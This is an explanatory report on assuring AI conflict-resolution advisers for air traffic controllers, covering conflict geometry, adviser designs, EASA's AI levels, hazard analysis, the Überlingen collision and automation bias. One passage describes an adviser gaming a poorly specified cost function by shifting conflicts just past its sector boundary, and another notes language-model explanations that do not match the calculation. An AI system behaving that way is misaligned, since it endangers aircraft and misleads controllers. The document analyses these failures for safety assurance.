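# Assurance of AI decision support for human operators in safety-critical control

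## Air traffic conflicts, the tools that advise on them and what assurance means

Decision support for safety-critical control is software that suggests actions to an operator, who keeps the decision and the responsibility for it. The operator may be an air traffic controller, an engineer in a power grid's control room or a railway signaller. Assurance is the work of showing, before such a tool enters service and throughout its use, that people using it will keep the operation safe. Most of the evidence comes from air traffic control, particularly from the task of resolving conflicts. Two aircraft are in conflict when they are predicted to come too close unless someone acts. A tool that suggests how to resolve a conflict is a conflict adviser, and each suggestion, such as a turn or a change of level for one aircraft, is an advisory.

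### What an en-route controller does

En-route controllers manage aircraft in climb, cruise and descent, outside the area immediately around airports. The airspace is divided into sectors with horizontal and vertical boundaries, each worked by one controller or a team of two. The controller issues clearances to pilots by radio, such as instructions to fly a certain heading, climb to a certain level or reduce speed. Pilots must follow these clearances.

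Clearances have to preserve the separation minimum, the least distance allowed between aircraft. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures that the British air traffic service NATS teaches its trainees, which are 5 nautical miles (NM) sideways or 1,000 feet vertically. A loss of separation occurs when a pair of aircraft has neither. Such events are rare. *Analysis of human and automated separation assurance at varying traffic levels* (Homola, 2008) cites 681 controller errors in the two more serious classes in the United States in 2005, when roughly 50,000 aircraft crossed its airspace each day. That is about one for every 27,000 flights, so a short trial of a new tool will probably contain none, whether or not controllers use the tool.

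Good controllers do more than maintain the minimum separation. NATS trainees learn to issue clearances that will keep aircraft apart even if the controller says nothing further, because a radio can fail and a busy controller can forget. An advisory that depends on a second instruction three minutes later may therefore be poor technique, even if it keeps the aircraft 5 miles apart. The controller also has to agree with neighbouring sectors the point and level at which each aircraft is handed over. Climbing an aircraft out of a conflict may break such an agreement, and the controller would then have to negotiate a new one.

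### Calculating a conflict

At its simplest, conflict detection is geometry. Treat one aircraft as fixed and describe the other by its relative position r and its relative velocity v. If neither aircraft turns or changes speed, the distance between them after a time t is |r + v t|. The square of that distance is |r|² + 2t(r·v) + t²|v|², a parabola in t, and setting its derivative to zero gives the time of closest approach:

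t* = −(r·v) / |v|²

The minimum distance is then |r + v t*|. A negative t* means that the aircraft are already moving apart.

Suppose a jet flies east at 480 knots, or 8 NM a minute, and a turboprop at the same level flies north at 360 knots, or 6 NM a minute. The turboprop is now 64 NM east and 45 NM south of the jet. Its position relative to the jet, in east and north coordinates, is r = (64, −45), and its relative velocity is v = (0, 6) − (8, 0) = (−8, 6). So r·v = −512 − 270 = −782, |v|² = 100, and the closest approach comes after −r·v/|v|² = 7.82 minutes. The relative position is then (1.44, 1.92), a distance of 2.4 NM. The aircraft would come within 5 NM of each other about 26 seconds before that and stay that close for about 53 seconds.

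Either aircraft can resolve the conflict by climbing or descending 1,000 feet in good time. The jet can also immediately turn right by 5 degrees and pass behind the turboprop at a distance of 6.7 NM. Turning left by 5 degrees instead would make the conflict slightly worse, with the two aircraft passing 2.0 NM apart.

These distances assume that the predicted speeds are exact, which they never are. If the wind makes the turboprop 5 per cent slower than predicted, the original miss distance shrinks from 2.4 to 0.5 NM; if 5 per cent faster, it grows to 4.2 NM. Designers therefore add a margin that increases with the look-ahead time. Hendrickx's *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC* gives the margins for ARGOS, a prototype conflict adviser, as 5 NM for the present moment, 6 NM one minute ahead and 8 NM eight minutes ahead. Under that rule the 5-degree turn is too small, but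 a 10-degree turn, which gives 11 NM, is enough. Two advisers that use different margins can therefore disagree about whether a manoeuvre is safe, even if both calculate the geometry correctly.

### Layers of protection

A conflict adviser is one of several defences, and its place among them depends on how far ahead each one looks.

Flow planners work hours ahead or longer, delaying or rerouting flights so that no sector receives more traffic than its controllers can handle. This makes conflicts less frequent but does not deal with any particular pair of aircraft. SMART, a new tool of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that the magazine Flying describes as a strategic planning tool, belongs to this layer.

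For conflicts about 20 minutes ahead, controllers use a conflict probe. It predicts each aircraft's path from its flight plan and latest clearance, compares the paths and marks pairs of aircraft that may come too close. European documents call this medium-term conflict detection. In the example above, a probe could mark the jet and the turboprop well before the controller would notice on the radar picture that their paths cross.

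The conflict adviser comes next, usually several minutes before the conflict would occur. It takes a conflict that the probe or its own prediction has found and proposes how to resolve it.

Short-term conflict alert warns the controller if nobody has acted by about two minutes before the loss of separation. It works mainly from the aircraft's tracked positions and movement, and it is a conflict alert in the strict sense because it indicates a conflict without offering a solution. The last layer is on board the aircraft and works in under a minute. This is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), whose successor is ACAS X. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) explains that TCAS displays nearby traffic to the pilots, then warns them of a possible collision and, if necessary, instructs them to make a vertical manoeuvre. Aviation documents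 call that instruction a "resolution advisory". The name is unfortunate, since pilots must obey the instruction at once, even against a controller's clearance. Calling it a "collision-avoidance command" distinguishes it from an advisory to a controller, who is free to reject it.

The earlier a tool gives advice, the more checking a controller can do. In 1991 the FAA simulated Conflict Resolution Advisory, which displayed a single resolution for each separation violation that the conflict alert function had predicted. The simulation measured how long controllers took to respond, including the time to notice, read and understand the message. That time matters a good deal when the violation is two minutes away, whereas eight minutes lets the controller look at the surrounding traffic and think of an alternative.

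### How conflict advisers are built

Even a conflict between two aircraft has many possible solutions. Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, note that controllers usually give headings in steps of 5 degrees and there are about 20 levels between 20,000 and 40,000 feet. That makes 72 headings × 20 levels = 1,440 combinations for one aircraft and about two million for a pair, without counting speed or timing. The designs below differ in how they reduce this number.

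In rule-based tools, engineers write down what experienced controllers do in each type of encounter. Homola describes one example step by step, the resolver that Heinz Erzberger developed at NASA's Ames Research Center. The program first identifies the type of conflict (both aircraft level, one climbing, and so on), then draws up a ranked list of manoeuvres, each for a particular aircraft, and sketches a simple path for each manoeuvre. It takes the first on the list and computes a full trajectory that accounts for the atmosphere, the aircraft's performance and operating procedures. If the aircraft cannot fly that trajectory, the program moves to the next manoeuvre. If it can, a conflict detector checks that the path resolves the original conflict without creating another one further along. The program uses the results of failed attempts in later ones. People can read such rules and trace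 an advisory back to them. According to Kent and colleagues, the weakness is in simpler rule-based systems that assume a standard manoeuvre will work in a familiar geometry and do not simulate far enough ahead to check.

In **optimisation**, the designer writes a cost function, for example extra distance plus a heavy penalty for any loss of separation, and an algorithm searches for the set of trajectories that minimises it. Evolutionary algorithms do this by altering candidate plans at random and keeping the better ones. Project Bluebird, a British research partnership, has built one agent on this principle and another on rules. The search can find solutions that no rule covers, but it can be slow in dense traffic, and controllers' preferences are hard to put into a formula. Kent and colleagues report that the results often meet the mathematical criteria but look erratic to a controller and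 are awkward to express in standard radio phrases.

**Supervised learning from past decisions.** A model learns from recorded conflicts and controllers' responses to predict what a controller would do in a new conflict. This should give high conformance, meaning that the advisory resembles what the controller would have done anyway. However, the records contain mediocre decisions as well as good ones, and few examples of the rare situations in which advice would be most useful. The news site Unmanned Airspace describes a trial in SESAR, the European air traffic research programme, that tested this approach with eight en-route controllers, each with more than ten years of experience. They worked traffic for three days under three conditions: with conflict detection alone, with detection plus advisories from a model trained on real controllers' decisions, and with detection plus advisories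 from a method based on expert judgement. SESAR considered it too early to give results.

A **reinforcement learning** program practises in a simulator, where it tries actions, receives a reward for keeping aircraft apart and moving them efficiently, and adjusts its policy over many runs. It needs no human-supplied rules or examples and copes well with many aircraft at once. Kent and colleagues list three problems. First, the learned policy is opaque and therefore difficult to verify. Second, it tends to issue a stream of tiny corrections to heading or speed that controllers could not pass on by voice and pilots would not welcome. One remedy is to merge these into single instructions. Third, researchers often simplify the simulated airspace to make the training work, so good scores there may not carry over to a real sector.

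A general-purpose language model could take a text description of the traffic and return an advisory with an explanation in ordinary language. The explanation is attractive but also hazardous, because a model can produce a fluent reason for a turn without correctly calculating where the turn leads. A separate program would have to check the geometry of every advisory. In September 2026, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency still listed large language models among emerging technologies for discussion, in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026).

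Real designs mix these approaches. ARGOS finds its solutions with heuristics, but its developers planned to use machine learning to predict each aircraft's speed and its rates of climb and descent. A learning component can therefore influence an advisory even when fixed rules produce it, and an assurance plan that covers only the final step would leave that component out.

### What is in use at the end of 2026

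Carvell and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that controllers' tools identify potential conflicts and predict flight paths "without offering suggestions of what actions to take". This is close to true, but overstated.

The clearest exception is at Maastricht, where EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, runs a centre that handles up to 5,500 flights a day. According to TU Delft (2024), the university whose research the tool builds on, the centre's earlier software identified potential conflicts and left the controller to find solutions. In March 2024 the centre introduced LORD, which displays the full range of safe and unsafe actions. LORD does not pick an action, but marking some as safe and others as unsafe is still advice, and it can mislead a controller in much the same way as an explicit suggestion.

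Other tools also come near the line. Since 2011 British controllers have had iFACTS, which shows potential conflicts at a new level before the controller clears an aircraft to it. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Enhanced conflict detection and resolution support tools ease complex traffic management tasks* reports simulations and a shadow-mode trial of "What-if" and "What-else" functions. A shadow-mode trial runs on live data without affecting the decisions of the controllers in charge. The first function tests a clearance that the controller has in mind, and the second looks for alternatives. SESAR, the programme's sponsor, declared the set ready for industrial development and estimated a modest gain in en-route controller productivity of 1.6 to 5.6 per cent. In the United States, the system that schedules arrivals generates speed advisories for controllers, according to the FAA definition in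 Angle of Attack's *Speed Advisory*. These explicitly suggest an action, but their purpose is to get aircraft to a point on time, not to resolve a conflict.

No tool that selects a resolution to an en-route conflict and presents it to the controller is known to be in operational service, so a narrower version of the claim does seem to hold. Besides the FAA's tool of 1991, Homola mentions two later attempts from around 2001, the American PARR and EUROCONTROL's CORA.

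The nearest candidate is ARGOS, a future system for Maastricht. EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* says it will show the set of conflict-free solutions, propose the best of them and, under certain conditions such as night traffic, carry them out by itself. Hendrickx, who headed the development of air traffic management at Maastricht, described two routes to that goal. The first gradually automates more functions for all traffic, and passes through a stage in which operators monitor a machine that makes most of the decisions. The second fully automates simple traffic from the start and then widens the range of traffic, to avoid that stage. Maastricht chose the second, along with decision support for complex traffic. In what appears to be the most recent public account of its status, Carvell and colleagues called ARGOS a prototype that was not yet in operation.

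### EASA's levels of AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI systems by how they divide decisions between machine and person. EASA set out Levels 1A to 3B in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. Its 2026 conference paper also describes a Level 0.

| Level | What the system does | Authority of the human user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to decisions | Not stated |
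| 1A | Helps the user to gather and analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Helps the user to decide | Full |
| 2A | Decides and acts under the user's direction; the user can check every decision and stop every action | Full |
| 2B | Takes some decisions and actions with relative independence; the user supervises and can intervene | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts; the user can override it when an alert calls for that | Limited |
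| 3B | Decides and acts with no user involved | Not applicable |

A conflict probe with a machine-learning component would be Level 1A, since it only predicts. A conflict adviser is Level 1B, even if it presents only some of the possible resolutions, or just one for the controller to accept or amend. The scheme in Issue 02 covers only systems that contain a machine-learning model, so an adviser made entirely of hand-written rules has no level under it. Issue 02 also gives no guidance on reinforcement learning. The proposed Issue 03 (EASA, 2026) adds reinforcement learning, rule-based ("symbolic") AI and Level 3. EASA took comments on it until 12 August 2026.

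A small design change can move a tool to a higher level. If the controller clicks "accept" and the system then sends the clearance to the aircraft by data link, the controller still makes the decision, but EASA places automatic execution of a user's decision in Level 2A. Elsewhere the same document allows some automatic action at Level 1, so the boundary is not entirely clear, and the applicant is to assume the higher level when in doubt. A system with several functions takes the level of its most autonomous one. If ARGOS contains machine learning and resolves night traffic by itself, it would therefore be at least Level 2, even though it only advises by day.

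The levels describe formal authority, so a controller who accepts every advisory without checking it has "full" authority in the table, just like one who checks each of them. EASA acknowledges this difficulty in its conference paper, warning that operators may trust a system too much or too little and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

### Verification, validation and the safety case

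Verification checks that a system meets its specification. Suppose an adviser's specification requires every advisory to keep two aircraft at least 8 NM apart at a closest approach eight minutes ahead. Engineers can run millions of simulated encounters and count the failures, or for some algorithms prove that there are none. Validation checks that the system serves its purpose in real use. An adviser might pass every simulated encounter and still fail validation because its turns keep sending aircraft into the next sector without coordination, or because controllers cannot judge its advice in the time they have. Verification would not find either problem because the specification does not mention them.

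Assurance covers both, together with the planning, records and monitoring that give other people grounds for confidence in the results. Engineers can trace each requirement of conventional software to the code that fulfils it, but they cannot do this with a trained model, because its behaviour comes from data. EASA therefore adds "learning assurance", which means planned and systematic actions to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process, and that the model performs well enough on new data and under disturbed conditions.

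A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The stated use includes the operating domain, which is the airspace, traffic, weather, equipment and data quality in which the tool is meant to work. Evidence from quiet traffic in one sector therefore provides little support for using the tool during a storm in another. The European regulation on air traffic services, which EASA quotes, defines a functional system as a combination of procedures, human resources and equipment. Under that definition, the safety case has to show that the controllers, their training and their working methods are safe, as well as the software.

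## Defining the tool's task and finding how its advice can be wrong

A safety argument for a system needs a written definition of the system's use. "Helps controllers to resolve conflicts" is too vague, because no test result could contradict it. The table below gives a more precise definition for a hypothetical en-route adviser, which is the example from here on. All the example's figures are assumptions.

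| Part of the definition | The example adviser |
|---|---|
| Intended function | For each predicted conflict, 4 to 12 minutes before the closest approach, display one advisory: a turn or a change of level for one aircraft, with a one-line reason. The predicted distance from all other traffic must be at least 8 NM sideways or 1,000 feet vertically. In busy traffic this gives about 10 advisories an hour. |
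| Operating domain | One sector between 25,000 and 39,000 feet; at most 18 aircraft at a time; radar positions no more than 10 seconds old; wind forecast no more than 6 hours old; no thunderstorms in the sector. |
| Prohibited uses | Conflicts less than 4 minutes away; aircraft in an emergency, in formation or out of radio contact; aircraft following a collision-avoidance command; treating the absence of an advisory as proof that there is no conflict; raising the sector's traffic limit or cutting its staff because the tool is there. |
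| Controller's role | Looks for conflicts as before, checks each advisory against the radar picture, accepts, changes or rejects it without having to give a reason, and issues the clearance by radio. The tool cannot transmit anything. |
| Missing or old data | The tool withdraws the advisories affected and marks the aircraft it no longer covers. If the wind forecast or the flight-plan link fails, it stops altogether and a red banner stays on the screen. |

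Inside the adviser, a machine-learning model predicts each aircraft's path. A search program then tries manoeuvres and ranks them by a cost function, and a third component writes the reason for the advice.

Each entry gives testers something to check. For example, a trial with 12 aircraft in the sector is weak evidence of how the tool performs with 18. Without the ban on raising the traffic limit, a sector could have more traffic than its controller can handle unaided, leaving the controller with no fallback when the red banner appears. The ban is still likely to be the least popular entry, since extra capacity is often the reason for buying such a tool.

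Agent Mallard, the experimental program that Kent and colleagues describe, is a useful model for defining the operating domain. It works in airspace where aircraft follow fixed GPS-guided routes. Its designers assume that pilots comply with clearances, that aircraft stay within 1 NM of their route, and that there is no severe weather or system failure. When these assumptions do not hold, control returns to people or other tools, but this does not specify who must notice the problem. In the example, the supervisor switches the tool off for thunderstorms, which a controller can see on the weather display, and the tool checks the age of its own data, because nobody sees that a wind forecast is seven hours old.

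### Errors in the predicted traffic

Every advisory depends on a prediction of where the aircraft will be. In the earlier case of the jet and the turboprop, a 5 per cent error in one aircraft's speed changed the miss distance by about 2 NM. Climbs are harder to predict because the rate of climb depends on the aircraft's weight, which the airline knows but which is usually not available to the ground system.

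Suppose the adviser proposes that a jet at 31,000 feet climb to 36,000 feet to pass above traffic that will cross its path at 35,000 feet in five minutes. At the predicted 1,500 feet a minute, the jet would reach 36,000 feet in 3 minutes 20 seconds. But it is carrying fuel for a long flight and climbs at only 800 feet a minute, so after five minutes it is at 35,000 feet, the same altitude as the crossing traffic.

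One defence is to simulate each candidate manoeuvre under many conditions before showing it. Mallard is designed to simulate the next hour with varying winds, pilots who respond slowly and a 15-minute loss of radio contact. This catches manoeuvres that work only if everything goes to plan. It cannot catch an error that the simulation and the predictor share, and Kent and colleagues accept that bad data or a bad model would carry through to the agent's decisions.

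Mallard also triggers instructions by the positions of aircraft instead of at fixed times. For example, an aircraft returns to its route when it is more than 5 NM to the side of the other aircraft. If the wind slows it down, it turns later.

A missed conflict is harder to notice because there is no advisory to check. For example, a controller tells a pilot by radio to stop climbing at 33,000 feet but forgets to enter this in the system. The adviser keeps predicting a climb to 37,000 feet and finds no conflict with an aircraft cruising at 33,000. A controller used to getting an advisory for every conflict may take the lack of one to mean there is no conflict, which is why the definition of the tool's task rules out that interpretation.

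Unfamiliar traffic can cause either kind of error. If a neighbouring country closes its airspace, diverted flights may cross the sector on routes that do not occur in the training data. The learned model will still produce a path for each flight, and the path will look as precise as any other. Rules have a similar weakness. Mallard chooses from a fixed library of manoeuvres and treats conflicts two aircraft at a time, so its designers expect that it may be unable to handle dense clusters. The limit of 18 aircraft would not exclude 15 aircraft on unfamiliar routes, so the operating domain probably also needs some measure of how unusual the traffic is.

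### Errors in the choice of manoeuvre

Even with a perfect prediction, the adviser can pick a bad manoeuvre. The most common worry is a turn that separates two aircraft but puts one of them in the path of a third. To deal with this, Mallard's algorithm takes the earliest conflict, applies the highest-ranked strategy and simulates the whole sector again. If a new conflict appears, it tries to resolve that one too, and after three levels of this it goes back and tries the next strategy. If every strategy fails, it sends both aircraft to unoccupied flight levels, ignores their agreed exit levels and alerts a human controller. Kent and colleagues count that outcome as a failure in their tests. An adviser can more simply display the conflict with the note "no solution found".

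The tool's advice may also violate a constraint that is missing from its data. Suppose the air force activates a danger area by telephone at 14:00, but the tool's airspace map doesn't change until 14:10. For those ten minutes, an advisory could send an aircraft through the area. Advising a turn towards a thunderstorm is less dangerous because the pilot will refuse, but the call wastes half a minute of the controller's time. The tool might also propose a descent to 32,000 feet when the next sector has agreed to take the aircraft at 36,000 and has other traffic lower down. Controllers will usually spot such errors if they know about the constraint and have time to think of it.

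A badly specified reward or cost function is harder to notice, because the program does exactly what its designers specified. If they penalise every loss of separation inside the sector, the lowest-penalty solution to some conflicts is to slow one aircraft so that the two meet just beyond the boundary. This improves the sector's statistics but leaves the neighbouring controller three minutes to resolve the conflict. Tests that score only the adviser's own sector would also reward this behaviour.

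### Unstable advice and false explanations

An adviser recalculates every few seconds. If two manoeuvres score almost the same, a tiny change in the radar data can reverse their ranking, and "turn right 10 degrees" becomes "turn left 15 degrees" while the controller is reading the first version to the pilot. Mallard prevents this by allowing only increases in the offset once it has moved an aircraft to the right, until the two aircraft have passed, but this also keeps a poor first choice in force. The example adviser could instead freeze each advisory for half a minute and withdraw it without a replacement if it becomes unsafe in that time.

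The one-line reason can be wrong even when the manoeuvre is right. For example, the line might read "descend to 32,000 feet, clear of all traffic" when the search had left out one aircraft because its radar position was too old. If a language model writes the line, the wording may not match the calculation at all. Mallard's explanations are safer in this respect because they record which conflict the program found, which strategy it chose and what condition triggers each instruction. But they repeat any error in the data, so "passes 8 NM behind" can match the calculation and still be wrong about the actual aircraft. Testers therefore need to compare the reason with the calculation, and the calculation with what the aircraft then did.

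### Advice that arrives too late

An advisory can be correct when the program calculates it and wrong by the time the aircraft turns. Take two aircraft flying straight at each other at the same level, each at 450 knots, and let one of them turn by 20 degrees. As their speeds are equal, the direction of their relative motion changes by half the turn, 10 degrees. If d is their distance apart when the turn begins, then

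miss distance = d × sin(10°)

When the aircraft are 35 NM apart, the turn gives a miss distance of 6.1 NM, which is more than the minimum of 5 NM. The aircraft are closing at 900 knots, or 15 NM a minute. If the controller takes 40 seconds to read the advisory, decide, call the pilot and hear the instruction repeated back, the aircraft will be 25 NM apart. The same turn then gives a miss distance of 4.3 NM, so separation is lost even though the controller followed correct advice.

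To keep 5 NM of separation, the turn must start at 28.8 NM or earlier, which leaves 25 seconds for everything that must happen before it. In practice there is less time, because the formula treats the turn as instantaneous.

This is why the definition has a four-minute limit. Four minutes before they meet, the two aircraft are 60 NM apart. A 20-degree turn then gives 10.4 NM of separation, or 8.7 NM after a delay of 40 seconds. The delay reduces separation by 1.7 NM in both cases, but here enough remains. The other remedy is to calculate the turn from where the aircraft will probably be when the pilot acts. At 25 NM, a 30-degree turn gives 6.5 NM. If the controller is quicker than expected and the turn starts at 35 NM, the error is on the safe side, because separation increases to 9.1 NM and the detour is only slightly longer.

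In *Conflict Detection and Resolution Considering Human–Machine and Air–Ground Interaction*, a 2025 paper from the SESAR project HYPERSOLVER, Chen, Ren and colleagues allow 2.76 seconds for the decision and 17.74 seconds for the radio exchange, both based on earlier studies of controllers. With that total of about 20 seconds, the head-on example ends with a separation of 5.2 NM, just above the legal minimum. The 40 seconds used above is an assumed figure for a controller who has to finish another call first. The 2.76 seconds comes from research on reaction times and seems very short for judging a machine's proposal.

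Chen and colleagues' main point is that most methods for resolving conflicts assume that aircraft carry out an advisory at once, whereas a controller can do only one thing at a time. Their program keeps a timetable of the controller's work and proposes only manoeuvres for which there is a free slot. It also favours solutions with a larger safety margin, which it measures by dividing the airspace into squares of 5 NM and counting how many rings of squares around the planned turning point would also be safe. In the cost function, one extra ring offsets 50 units of delay, apparently seconds, and Chen and colleagues leave the effect of that choice to later work. Such a weighting belongs in the safety review because it determines how much safety margin the tool gives up to save time.

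The tests simulated traffic at a single level in a 100 by 100 NM square, with 40 to 160 flights an hour. The program resolved every conflict at 60 flights an hour, reportedly twice the real maximum. At 160, its success rate was up to 24.3 per cent lower than that of a version with no limits on the controller's workload.

In the simulation, the version without limits had its advice carried out exactly on time, so its higher score reflects how much easier the problem becomes without the delay. The geometry alone establishes that a real delay can make such advice fail. The comparison does not measure how often this would happen, and no human controllers took part, so the frequency in service is still unknown. Planning for slow responses can also reserve more of the controller's time than is needed. The program set aside up to 79.8 per cent, while the simulated controllers used less than 49.1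 per cent.

The tool also adds a delay. *AIRHILT* (Garib, Kambhampaty and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulator for assistants that combine radio speech, camera images and aircraft position reports. In runway scenarios, the test assistant took about 7.7 seconds on average to give its first warning, and speech recognition alone averaged 5.9 seconds. At the closing speed above, two aircraft get 1.9 NM closer in 7.7 seconds. An adviser that uses only radar and flight plans avoids most of this delay. Chen and colleagues' program never took more than 1.68 seconds to update.

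### The Überlingen collision

Some failures begin in the equipment and rules around the adviser. The best-documented case is the 2002 collision near Überlingen, on Lake Constance, where equipment had stopped working without the controller's knowledge and one crew received contradictory instructions from two sources. The accident involved neither AI nor a conflict adviser.

On the night of 1 July, a Tupolev with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing tracks, both under the control of the Zurich centre. According to BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German investigation, technicians there had put the radar system into a reduced mode that night while they changed the sector layout. The controller knew that this raised the separation minimum from 5 to 7 NM, but not that it also removed the visual conflict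 alert from his screens. Nothing on the display showed this, his briefing did not cover it, and the written notice, which he had not read, mentioned the reduced mode but did not explain this effect.

The direct telephone lines were also off, and the backup line had a fault. The controller's colleague had gone to rest, a habit management had tolerated for years. This left the controller alone at two workstations with separate radio frequencies, trying to phone Friedrichshafen airport about a late arrival.

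| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 128 | Controllers in Karlsruhe, the neighbouring centre, get a conflict alert. They try eleven times to phone Zurich. |
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic. |
| 43 | The Zurich controller tells the Tupolev to descend. |
| 36 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing descends; so does the Tupolev. |
| 32 | An audible conflict alert sounds once in Zurich. Nobody hears it. |
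| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to descend. |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent. The controller misses the call, which overlaps with one from the late arrival. |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. All 71 people die. |

BFU concluded that the visual alert would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision, leaving the controller ample time to act. A EUROCONTROL simulation showed that the two TCAS collision-avoidance commands would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had obeyed them. The controller's instruction came late, but it would also have prevented the collision if TCAS had not issued its commands. Together, the two sources of instructions led both aircraft to descend.

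The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out that TCAS was commanding a climb, and the pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. Their operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. BFU found the international rules incomplete and partly contradictory, and recommended that pilots be required to follow the collision-avoidance command whatever the controller says. It also recommended an indication at the controller's workstation whenever the conflict alert is unavailable.

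The red banner in the example adviser's definition follows from that second recommendation. The conflict of instructions is harder to rule out. In 2002 TCAS did not automatically report its commands to the ground, and BFU recommended developing a link to do so. Without that link, an adviser cannot detect that its advice contradicts a command in the cockpit. Withdrawing every advisory once a conflict between aircraft is less than four minutes away separates the advice from TCAS commands in time, since TCAS acts within the last minute.

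### Hazard analysis of one advisory

The failures described so far were identified through experience and common sense. Hazard analysis is a systematic way to look for them, preferably before anyone builds the tool. A single advisory, "turn the jet right 20 degrees", can serve as an example.

**Functional hazard assessment** starts from what the tool is supposed to do. Analysts ask what happens if the function is absent, wrong or late, and whether anyone would notice. They then grade the severity of each effect and set a tolerable frequency. If the tool fails and the red banner appears, the effect is minor because the controller works as before. If it fails without indication, the effect is more serious because the controller may be waiting for advice that will not come. Advice to make an incorrect turn that looks plausible could lead directly to a loss of separation, so it must have the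 lowest tolerable frequency of the three.

**System-theoretic process analysis** (STPA) examines how a system is controlled. John Thomas's chapter in the *STPA Handbook* divides it into four steps. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent, such as deaths, and the hazards that can lead to them. One sample hazard is that aircraft violate the separation minimum. Analysts then draw a diagram of who controls what. In air traffic control, the controller gives clearances to pilots, the pilots control the aircraft, and radar and radio calls carry information back. The adviser has no authority over the controller, so its output is information and the action to analyse is the clearance.

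In the third step, analysts look for contexts where that action would be unsafe. The handbook lists four ways this can happen, and a heading illustrates them well because it stays in force until the controller changes it.

| How the clearance is unsafe | Example | How the adviser could contribute | Resulting requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | The controller leaves the jet on a converging course. | The adviser has failed, and the controller is waiting for it. | Show at all times whether the tool is working. |
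| Given in the wrong context | The jet turns right into the path of a third aircraft. | The third aircraft entered the sector after the calculation. | Recheck each advisory against all traffic until the controller acts on it. |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The jet turns at 25 NM instead of 35. | The calculation assumed an immediate turn. | Allow for the delay, and remove advisories that have expired. |
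| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The jet returns to its route before the aircraft have passed, or flies on out of the sector. | The advisory disappears once the controller accepts it. | Keep showing when the jet can return to its route. |

The fourth step is to work out why each of these might happen. A controller may have received wrong information, misread or ignored correct information, received it too late, or never had it. This step also covers safe clearances that nobody carries out, for instance because two radio calls overlap.

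Analysts may not dismiss an unsafe action on the grounds that the controller would notice it or the conflict alert would catch it. STPA requires them to assume the worst case, in which such safeguards do not work, as happened with the visual conflict alert at Überlingen.

The STPA Handbook promotes its own method and criticizes older ones as too focused on component failures. Late advice supports this criticism, because aircraft can come too close even when the program, the controller and the pilot all perform as specified. But STPA does not produce the frequencies that a safety case needs, so it makes sense to use STPA to find the hazards and functional hazard assessment to decide how rare each must be.

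### Estimating the risk

A first estimate of how often the adviser causes harm needs three numbers:

unsafe clearances per hour = advisories per hour × P(unsafe) × P(accepted given unsafe)

P(unsafe) is the share of advisories that would lead to a loss of separation if the controller passed them on and nobody stepped in. The last factor is the share of those that the controller accepts. If the tool gives 10 advisories an hour, one in 1,000 is unsafe, and controllers accept 30 per cent of the unsafe ones, then they accept 10 × 0.001 × 0.3 = 0.003 unsafe advisories an hour, or one in about 333 hours. In a sector open 16 hours a day, that is about one every three weeks. Many of these would not end in a loss of separation, because the controller would correct the clearance or the conflict alert would sound in time.

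Developers can estimate P(unsafe) in simulation, though failures this rare take many runs. The acceptance rate has to come from experiments with people, and it is not independent of P(unsafe). If better software halves the number of unsafe advisories, but controllers who see fewer errors then accept 60 per cent of the unsafe ones instead of 30, they still accept the same number of unsafe advisories.

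The estimate also depends on the traffic in which the team measures acceptance. Suppose a tenth of the advisories occur in difficult traffic, where 5.5 in 1,000 are unsafe and busy controllers accept 60 per cent of the unsafe ones. In the remaining, easier traffic, 0.5 in 1,000 are unsafe and controllers accept 30 per cent of those. Overall, one advisory in 1,000 is still unsafe, but controllers now issue one unsafe clearance every 215 hours. A team that measured acceptance only in the easier traffic would have calculated one every 333 hours.

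The equation leaves out conflicts that the tool misses. They need a separate term, the number missed per hour multiplied by the probability that the controller misses them too.

Correct advice will also prevent some of the mistakes that controllers make without a tool. Assume that an unaided controller mishandles one conflict in 1,000 and that the adviser averts half of these errors. With 10 conflicts an hour, the adviser prevents 10 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.005 unsafe clearances an hour and causes 0.003, so it improves safety. If the controller mishandles only one conflict in 5,000, the adviser prevents 0.001 an hour and still causes 0.003, so it makes the sector less safe. The break-even point for an unaided controller is six mishandled conflicts in 10,000.

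The value of the example adviser therefore depends on how often controllers make errors without it. Official statistics are of limited help, because counts such as the 681 American errors of 2005 include only mistakes that ended in a loss of separation, not those that someone corrected in time. A developer who claims a net benefit would also have to measure the unaided error rate, with the same controllers and traffic.

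## How controllers come to over-rely on advice or to ignore it

The risk estimate for the example adviser assumed that controllers accept 30 per cent of its unsafe advisories. That share would be very low for a controller with time to check each advisory against the radar picture, and nearly 100 per cent for one who had stopped checking. The share a real controller accepts depends on workload, how the tool has behaved so far and how much effort a check takes. Controllers may also ignore the tool, in which case it prevents no errors. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation*, call over-reliance "misuse" and its opposite "disuse", and both terms recur in the research.

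### Attention and the cost of checking

Complacency means monitoring an automated tool less than its reliability warrants. Automation bias means following a tool's output instead of checking other information, including when the output is wrong. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both and concluded that they overlap and that attention is central to both. Researchers had previously treated them as separate problems.

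Complacency comes from divided attention rather than a character flaw. In the same minute, a controller listens to pilots repeating clearances, telephones the next sector about a handover and watches a slow climb. Something has to get less attention, and a tool that is nearly always right is the least likely to cause a problem if neglected. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task in this way.

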